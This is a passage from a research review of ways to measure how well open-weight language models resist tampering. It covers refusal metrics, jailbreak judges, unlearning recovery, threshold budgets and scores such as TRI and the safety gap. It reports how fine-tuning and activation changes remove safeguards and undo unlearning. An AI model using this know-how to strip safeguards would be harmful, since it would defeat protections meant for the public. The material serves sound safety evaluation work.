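Only some of these accounts give a developer anything to test before publishing a model's weights. Guo and colleagues measured their 11.2-fold increase in a model that had already been damaged. A developer could use the collapse theorem to forecast the effect of a particular course of fine-tuning if $\gamma$ were practical to compute.

Chen and colleagues offer a guarantee that needs only the released model. Let $p$ be its average safety score, from 0 to 1, when random noise of size $\sigma$ is added to every weight. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance $D$, the safety score of the fine-tuned model with the same kind of noise is at least

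$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{D}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This holds for any fine-tuning, harmful or not. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers found $p \geq 0.9$ at $\sigma = 0.003$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, the guaranteed score falls to one half once $D$ reaches $1.28 \times 0.003$, or about 0.004. The noise itself moves the weights by about 250. The guarantee is sound, but practically any real fine-tuning goes far beyond it, and an attacker has no reason to add the noise.

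VISAGE's prediction is the easiest to check. The score can be computed without fine-tuning, and a model with a higher score should be safer after the same tampering. The two Llama versions with extra safety training would be a good test, because both started at 0% and finished 26 points apart under full fine-tuning. If the 10,000-example version had the higher VISAGE score beforehand, the score would have detected a difference that the refusal test missed.

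Even then, a single number per model couldn't predict the outcome of every kind of tampering. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the 10,000-example Llama was safer than the released one under full fine-tuning but less safe under LoRA.

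## Measuring each property separately

VISAGE averages a model's safety over many altered versions of its weights, including some that are barely altered. A model with stronger refusals at release therefore tends to score higher, even if tampering breaks it just as quickly. Several other scores mix the two properties in similar ways. When a study uses such a score to test whether refusal strength predicts tamper resistance, part of the measured relationship comes from the score already including refusal strength.

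### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The cheapest way to measure baseline refusal strength is to search a model's answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{\text{answers containing a refusal phrase}}{\text{requests in the test}}.$$

Papers on jailbreaks often report the share of answers not counted as refusals, which they call the attack success rate (ASR). Different papers search for different phrases to detect refusals, so two papers can give different refusal rates for the same answers.

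An answer with no refusal phrase can also be useless. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model answered each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. Every request got at least one answer with no refusal phrase, so keyword matching gave a success rate of 100%. The author read the answers and put the rate at about 42%, and some of the supposed successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. The 42% is one person's informal judgment, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

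In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), all the judge models that work from written instructions were good at telling refusals from harmful answers, but they tended to overrate answers that promise a step-by-step guide and then stop. One judge also severely overrated irrelevant replies, with an average score of 4.4, and replies that only repeated the request, with an average of 4.7. StrongREJECT's instructions avoid this error by having the judge treat irrelevant replies as refusals.

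Automated judges can disagree about which of two models is safer. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automated judges with human labels on answers from Llama 2 and Llama 3 under the same jailbreak. By the human labels, the jailbreak succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One judge's labels gave success rates of 4.4% on Llama 2 and 1.9% on Llama 3, while another's gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The first judge missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful answers, mostly ones that supplied misinformation. The second labeled 34 answers harmful that humans had labeled safe, and 32 of those were refusals.

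All eight judges rated removing refusals by altering a model's internals as far more effective than the jailbreak, with gaps of 58 to 91 percentage points. The choice of judge is therefore unlikely to hide a complete loss of refusals. But it can easily change the order of two models that start only a few points apart, as they do in most comparisons of baseline strength.

### Safe answers and broken answers

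A model can respond safely to a harmful request without refusing it, for example by explaining the dangers and pointing to sources of help. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) measured compliance and harmfulness separately. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on harmless data and gave them 1,840 unsafe requests from four collections. For the models trained on general instructions, one judge recorded whether the model had complied and another whether the answer was harmful.

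Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, so some of the answers that weren't refusals were safe. In the smallest Llama model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth pass through the training data, harmful answers became rarer while compliance rose, so whether further training seemed to make the model safer depended on which judge a researcher used. Measuring baseline refusal strength requires the compliance judge by definition. But newer models may have learned to give safe answers instead of refusing, in which case the compliance rate alone would understate their safety.

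The study also found that some models fine-tuned on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions replied to harmful requests with a single letter or word. The harmfulness judge mislabeled many of these replies as unsafe. This error probably explains much of the rise in one Qwen model's harmfulness rate, from 27.0% to 48.7%, after the model, which has 4 billion weights, was trained on multiple-choice science questions.

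Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the *perplexity* of the answers next to the safety score. For an answer of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right),$$

where a separate language model supplies the probabilities. A perplexity of 20 means that this model was on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 20. Incoherent answers have a high perplexity, so a rise in measured harm that comes with a jump in perplexity deserves suspicion.

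The choice of requests also affects the results. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model on one of the four collections of requests and more on another. The *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each answer, can also change the results. Fraser and colleagues found that the Llama models they tested gave more harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Published safety tests have used temperatures from 0.01 to 1. A comparison of a model before and after tampering is meaningful only if the judge, the requests and the temperature stay the same.

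### Harmless requests

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones, and another refuses 97% and 3%. The first model has the higher refusal score but is much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Wang and colleagues' work on harmless fine-tuning data suggests that the first model may also lose its refusals more easily.

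Refusal tests need harmless requests as well as harmful ones, preferably harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, a widely used set, has 250 such harmless requests and 200 unsafe ones.

Harmless requests can also be used to test a jailbreak judge, because every flag is a mistake. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) ran its yes-or-no judge on answers to harmless requests, and the judge flagged between 61% and 70% of them. On harmful requests, the judge's attack success rate (ASR) was within a percentage point of one minus the refusal rate, so the judge was only detecting the absence of a refusal. The paper therefore does not report an ASR.

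### When every model scores zero

Many released models refuse every request in a standard test, and a tie at 0% says little about which one is stronger. Imagine that one model gives a harmful answer 0.5% of the time and another 0.05% of the time, whatever the request. On a test of 330 requests with one answer each, the first model scores exactly zero with probability

$$(1 - 0.005)^{330} \approx 19\%,$$

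and the second with probability 85%. So the two can easily tie, although one is ten times as likely to comply.

Sampling more answers per request distinguishes the two models. With 100 answers per request, the first model would give at least one harmful answer to about 39% of the requests, and the second to about 5%. But judging errors also accumulate. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of the requests even if the model never complied. The keyword result of 100% described above is an extreme case of this problem. It is better to report the share of all answers that are harmful and to have people read the flagged ones.

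Harder requests can also distinguish models with tied scores. For example, the two Llama versions that refused almost everything on one test differed widely on StrongREJECT. The refusal-compliance margin gives a number for every request, even when the model always refuses, but measuring it requires access to the model's internal signals.

A graded score can also reveal changes that a count misses. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of the answers their models gave to requests for hate speech. As fine-tuning continued, the Mistral model's answers became more toxic on average and more variable. The Llama model complied with more harmful requests overall, but the toxicity of its answers changed much less.

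### Final scores under a utility limit

The most direct measure of tamper resistance, and the one TamperBench uses, is how harmful a model becomes after a fixed amount of tampering, provided it stays useful. The limit on lost utility matters a great deal. When Hossain and colleagues removed that limit and picked the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro had fallen from 59% to 18%.

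The choice of test matters less in TamperBench, though it still matters. When tampering raised StrongREJECT scores, it tended to raise scores on three other harm tests, with correlations of 0.71, 0.54 and 0.66. When MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by at least a tenth, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least that much in 79% to 89% of cases.

Multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning away a model's safeguards hardly changed its multiple-choice accuracy, but typically made its written answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse.

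TamperBench also sets its utility limit relative to the defended model before tampering, so it does not penalise a defence that has already ruined the model. The TAR model began at 18% on MMLU-Pro, so a tampered version needed only about 16% to count as useful. Comparing utility with the undefended model would fix this.

A final score has the advantage of measuring the tampered model, which is the one the public faces. As a measure of resistance, it has two weaknesses. It depends on a single tampering budget, which may be so large that every model fails. It also partly reflects the starting score, because a model that was already harmful, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, needs little tampering to become very harmful.

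### Why change scores mislead

Subtracting the starting score looks like the obvious correction. It makes matters worse. Call the harm before tampering $X$, the harm afterward $Y$, and the change $D = Y - X$. Then

$$\mathrm{cov}(X, D) = \mathrm{cov}(X, Y) - \mathrm{var}(X).$$

If the two scores are uncorrelated across models and have equal variance, the first term is zero but the second isn't, and the correlation between the starting score and the change is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or about −0.71. If tampering raises every model to the same final score, the correlation is exactly −1. For example, models that start at 5%, 20% and 60% and all end at 90% rise by 85, 70 and 30 points, so the model with the strongest refusals appears the most fragile even though all three end up equally harmful.

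The eight unlearning methods tested by Che and colleagues show the effect in real data. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio before tampering had a correlation of −0.16 with accuracy afterward. From the same sums, its correlation with the change is

$$\frac{-34.25 - 57.875}{\sqrt{57.875 \times 961.875}} \approx -0.39.$$

Nothing about the models is different, only the subtraction.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that the unlearning methods that look best before relearning are undone the most by it. Zephyr chat models treated with RMU and RSV both started near chance, then regained 27.8 and 26.9 percentage points, respectively. This may reflect a real weakness in the methods, but a model near chance also has the most to regain, so some of the pattern would appear even without such a weakness.

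The same study shows another way a change score can mislead. Unlearning by gradient ascent had damaged Zephyr so badly that it answered only 26.3% of general questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the unlearned subject raised that to 54.5% and raised accuracy on the subject itself by 16.5 points. The rise in general accuracy suggests that fine-tuning had partly repaired general damage to the model, though the 16.5-point gain alone would look like dangerous knowledge returning.

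### The fraction recovered

For unlearned knowledge, a natural refinement is to divide the gain by the amount that unlearning had removed:

$$R = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{\text{original} - \text{before}}.$$

A value of 0 means tampering restored none of the lost score, and 1 means it restored all of it. The original accuracy of Che and colleagues' models was 70%. Tampering raised ELM's accuracy from 24% to 71%, for a value of $47/46 \approx 1.02$. It raised RMU's from 26% to 57% ($31/44 \approx 0.70$) and TAR's from 28% to 36% ($8/42 \approx 0.19$). The other five methods fall between 0.84 and 0.93.

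ELM's value is above 1 because the denominator uses the original model's score before tampering. The same attacks raised that score from 70% to 71%, so the score after tampering is a fairer denominator, and it gives ELM a value of exactly 1. The value above 1 therefore doesn't mean that tampering taught ELM new biology.

The final score, the change and the fraction recovered rank these eight methods in the same order, apart from one tie, because the methods all started within eight points of one another. The rankings differ when the starting scores are further apart. Xiao and colleagues tested methods on computer-security questions, where the original model scored 57.6%. MLP Breaking with CIR went from 20.2% to 37.2%, and RMU with both additions went from 31.7% to 43.3%. MLP Breaking with CIR is more resistant by final score, but RMU with both additions is more resistant by change, because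 it gained 11.6 points compared with 17.0. The fraction recovered is 0.45 for both.

The fraction still depends on the starting score, which appears in both its numerator and denominator. A method that ends at 57% has recovered 0.70 of the knowledge if it started at 26%, but 0.57 if it started at 40%. When unlearning has removed very little, the denominator is close to zero, and small errors in the scores can change the result a lot. TAR's 0.19 also doesn't reflect its near-total loss of fluency.

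The meaning of "original" isn't obvious for refusals, but an undefended version of the same model after the same tampering is a more sensible reference than the base model. Although the base model may never have refused, it may also be too incoherent to give harmful answers, as the Mistral base model was in TamperBench.

### The budget needed to cross a threshold

Instead of fixing the budget and measuring harm, researchers can fix a level of harm and measure the budget. For a threshold $h$, this is

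$$B_h = \min\{\, b : \text{harm}(b) \geq h \ \text{ and } \ \text{utility}(b) \geq 0.9\,\text{utility}(0) \,\}.$$

This measure fits the definition of tamper resistance best, since it directly measures how much tampering a safeguard survives. It also avoids the ceiling, because two models that both end at 90% may have taken 50 and 5,000 steps to get there. In Guo and colleagues' LoRA experiment, the Llama model with 256 safety examples passed 20% within 100 examples, and its Qwen counterpart did so somewhere between 100 and 5,000. The main practical drawback is that precise values need many measurements along the way, as the width of the second range shows.

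If a model hasn't crossed the threshold when the tampering stops at 500 steps, its budget is "more than 500", which statisticians call a *censored* value. Recording it as 500, or dropping the model, makes the most resistant models look weaker than they are. A median avoids the problem as long as more than half of the runs cross.

A predictor can seem weak or strong depending on whether it is tested against the amount of forgotten knowledge that returns in relearning or the number of steps that takes. Song and colleagues found that the internal access to forgotten knowledge they audited had a correlation of only +0.35 with the amount, but −0.70 with the number of steps.

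A budget describes a model under one kind of tampering, and details that look harmless can change it. For example, suppose a toy model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $abx$. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical outputs. But a small training step changes the product $ab$ in proportion to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the model with the second pair initially learns about 50 times as fast.

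Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to two models from *Deep Ignorance*, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They fine-tuned both on biology questions and recorded how many steps each took to first get 60% of the training questions right. The median was 125 steps for the unfiltered model and 150 for the filtered one. Rescaling the filtered model's weights without changing its outputs reduced the number of steps to 125. Rescaling the unfiltered model's weights in the other direction increased the number to 225.

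The paper makes a sound and important point that a ranking by budget can depend on how a model's weights happen to be scaled, which an attacker can easily change. But it goes too far in concluding that filtering may give little or no resistance once this effect is taken into account. The runs used three random seeds and lasted only 293 steps, against 10,000 in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, and a model can reach the threshold partly by memorising the training questions. On questions kept out of the training, the rescaled filtered model reached 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, although the difference is within the noise.

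Rosati and colleagues also prove that removing knowledge completely doesn't guarantee a large budget. In their simplest example, the input $x$ is 1 or −1, the right answer equals $x$, and the model's output is $ax$. With $a = 0$, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The training loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, so one gradient step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1 and the model gets everything right. Language models are far more complex, but the example rules out any general proof that missing information alone makes a model resistant. Testers have to measure the budget, and the relevant value for a determined attacker is the smallest one across all available kinds of tampering.

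### Following the whole curve

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) show how much a test at a single fine-tuning budget can miss. They applied six defences to four chat models and fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples for 3,375 steps at three training intensities, measuring harm and capability at 21 points during training. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, and the StrongREJECT score rose by 0.37 on average. On Llama 3.1 at the highest intensity, the six defended versions finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

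Testers need the capability curves to tell what kind of failure occurred. With a defence called Vaccine, Llama 2's harm score rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while its capability rose from 0.45 to 0.54, so the attacker got a model that was both harmful and more capable. With another defence, VAA, Qwen3's harm score peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 because further training had nearly halved the model's capability. A tester who looked only at the last point would have missed the peak. VAA kept Zephyr's harm score below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model started with a capability of 0.43, compared with 0.66 for the undefended version.

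Each run used a single seed, so small differences between defences may be noise. The curves also overstate how much training a quick attack needs, because training intensity increased gradually at the start of each long run. An attacker planning a short run would increase it sooner.

### TamperTest's integral

In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed compress the two curves into one number, the *tamper resistance integral* (TRI). At each point $t$ in a fine-tuning run of length $T$, safety is one minus accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. The integral averages their product over the run:

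$$\mathrm{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \times \text{Capability}(t)\; dt.$$

(The paper's own formula leaves out the division by $T$, but its scores make sense only with it.)

Because TRI multiplies safety by capability, a model can't score well by being safe but useless, or capable but dangerous. TRI multiplies the two at each point in a run before averaging, so a model also gets no credit for having them at different times. For example, a model with perfect safety and no capability in the first half of a run, and the reverse in the second half, has a TRI of zero. Multiplying the averages instead would give it $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

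Dahlgren and Muhamed measured eleven models every 100 steps over 500 steps, with four kinds of fine-tuning.

| Rank | Model | TRI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-3-Mini | 0.358 |
| 2 | Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 0.334 |
| 3 | Llama 3, 8 billion, with LAT | 0.321 |
| 4 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.320 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.316 |
| 6 | Llama 3, 8 billion, with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
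| 7 | Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.284 |
| 8 | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.277 |
| 9 | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.212 |
| 10 | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.194 |
| 11 | Llama 3, 8 billion, with TAR | 0.145 |

TAR came last despite an average safety of 0.917, because its average capability was only 0.144. (The paper's text gives its TRI as 0.161, which would also be last.) A safety of 0.917 means that TAR answered about 8% of questions correctly. Random guessing would get 25% right, for a safety of 0.75, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

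The gaps in the middle of the table are too small to interpret. Each test had only 100 questions, and changing one training setting moved the score of Llama 3.1 from 0.314 to 0.292, a larger shift than the difference between ranks 3 and 5. The paper says the Llama model with LAT outperformed the undefended one, but the lead is only 0.005. The two also have different base models, since LAT was applied to Llama 3 and the undefended model is Llama 3.1.

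More seriously, the TRI doesn't separate the two properties. Suppose two models both keep a capability of 0.60 throughout. The first has a constant safety of 0.60, so its score is $0.60 \times 0.60 = 0.36$. The second falls evenly from a safety of 0.75 to 0.40, which averages 0.575, so its score is $0.575 \times 0.60 = 0.345$. The first model ranks higher for tamper resistance, but it got 40% of the biology questions right throughout and may never have had a safeguard to lose. The second started with no measurable knowledge and ended up getting 60% right.

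Most of the eleven models had no special protection for biology knowledge, so their rankings probably reflect their knowledge of biology and their general ability. Phi-3-Mini may have come first because it had learned little hazardous biology, though Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its synthetic training data made it more robust.

The TRI also depends on the length of the run. If the second model lost its safety evenly over the first 100 steps and then stayed at 0.40, its TRI would be 0.345 after 100 steps but 0.242 after 5,000. The integral mostly measures the starting point when the run is very short and the end when it is very long. The TRI is useful for spotting a defence that sacrifices too much capability, but a report has to show the underlying curves alongside it.

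### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues ask a different question: how much danger do a model's refusals hide? They estimate a model's *effective dangerous capability* by multiplying its accuracy $A$ on WMDP by the share $C$ of harmful requests it complies with. The *safety gap* is the difference between a model without its safeguards and the same model with them:

$$\text{safety gap} = A_{\text{without}}\, C_{\text{without}} - A_{\text{with}}\, C_{\text{with}}.$$

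The two factors must be measured separately because refusals would otherwise lower the knowledge score as well. WMDP's questions are mostly harmless, so models seldom refuse them. As a further precaution, the researchers record which of the four options the model gives the highest probability, even if it would have refused to answer.

In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful biology requests, while the tampered models complied with up to 95%. If both the smallest and the largest model reached 95% compliance, their effective dangerous capability would be $0.55 \times 0.95 \approx 0.52$ and $0.85 \times 0.95 \approx 0.81$.

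With their safeguards in place, all the Llama models stayed below 0.05 except the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied more often. The gap therefore widened as the models grew, and Qwen2.5 models showed the same pattern. In a refusal test at release, the smallest and largest models would have appeared about equally safe, though a failure of the largest model's refusals could have led to much more harm.

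A larger gap doesn't mean that a model is easier to tamper with. The gap grows here because larger models know more, and it would grow even if their refusals took ten times as much tampering to remove. The gap also measures a change, so a model that complied with everything from the start would have a gap of zero. The capability without safeguards is more informative. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that even this number may be too high, because a model can do well on harmless multiple-choice questions and still be poor at answering dangerous ones.

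### What to report

No single number keeps the two properties apart. A set of separate measurements does, and most studies already collect some of them.

| Measurement | How to report it | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests, several answers each; a knowledge test for ignorance-based safeguards | Taking blanket refusal or a tie at zero for equal strength |
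| Harm at several budgets | The same requests, judge and temperature each time, from very light tampering to the level where an undefended model fails | Comparing models only where all have survived or all have failed |
| Utility at the same budgets | Both accuracy and the quality of written answers, relative to the undefended model | Crediting a defence for breaking the model |
| Kinds of tampering | Separate results for harmless fine-tuning, harmful fine-tuning and changes to activations | Treating resistance to accidents as resistance to attack |
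| Random seeds | The average and the worst of several runs | Mistaking luck for durability |

A reader can use these figures to calculate any of the summary scores, including the budget needed to cross a threshold. Comparing the model with an undefended version put through the same tampering shows how much of the resistance comes from the safeguard.

To find out whether baseline strength predicts resistance, researchers should compare the baseline with the harm at a fixed budget, or with the budget needed to reach a fixed level of harm, but never with the change in harm. Even the required budget depends partly on the starting score, because a model that starts at 30% harmful answers is closer to 50% than one that starts at zero. Comparing models within narrow bands of starting scores reduces this overlap. Each band needs enough models to compare, which is a stronger reason to test many models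 than any gain in precision.

The average over seeds is the right figure for a company worried about accidents, and the worst run is right for an open release, where an attacker can keep trying. Testing four kinds of tampering with five seeds each takes 20 runs per model, and measuring each run at six budgets makes 120 tests. TamperBench used far more runs, 320 per model, but it used them to search for the most damaging fine-tuning settings. A study that skips this search will overestimate resistance.
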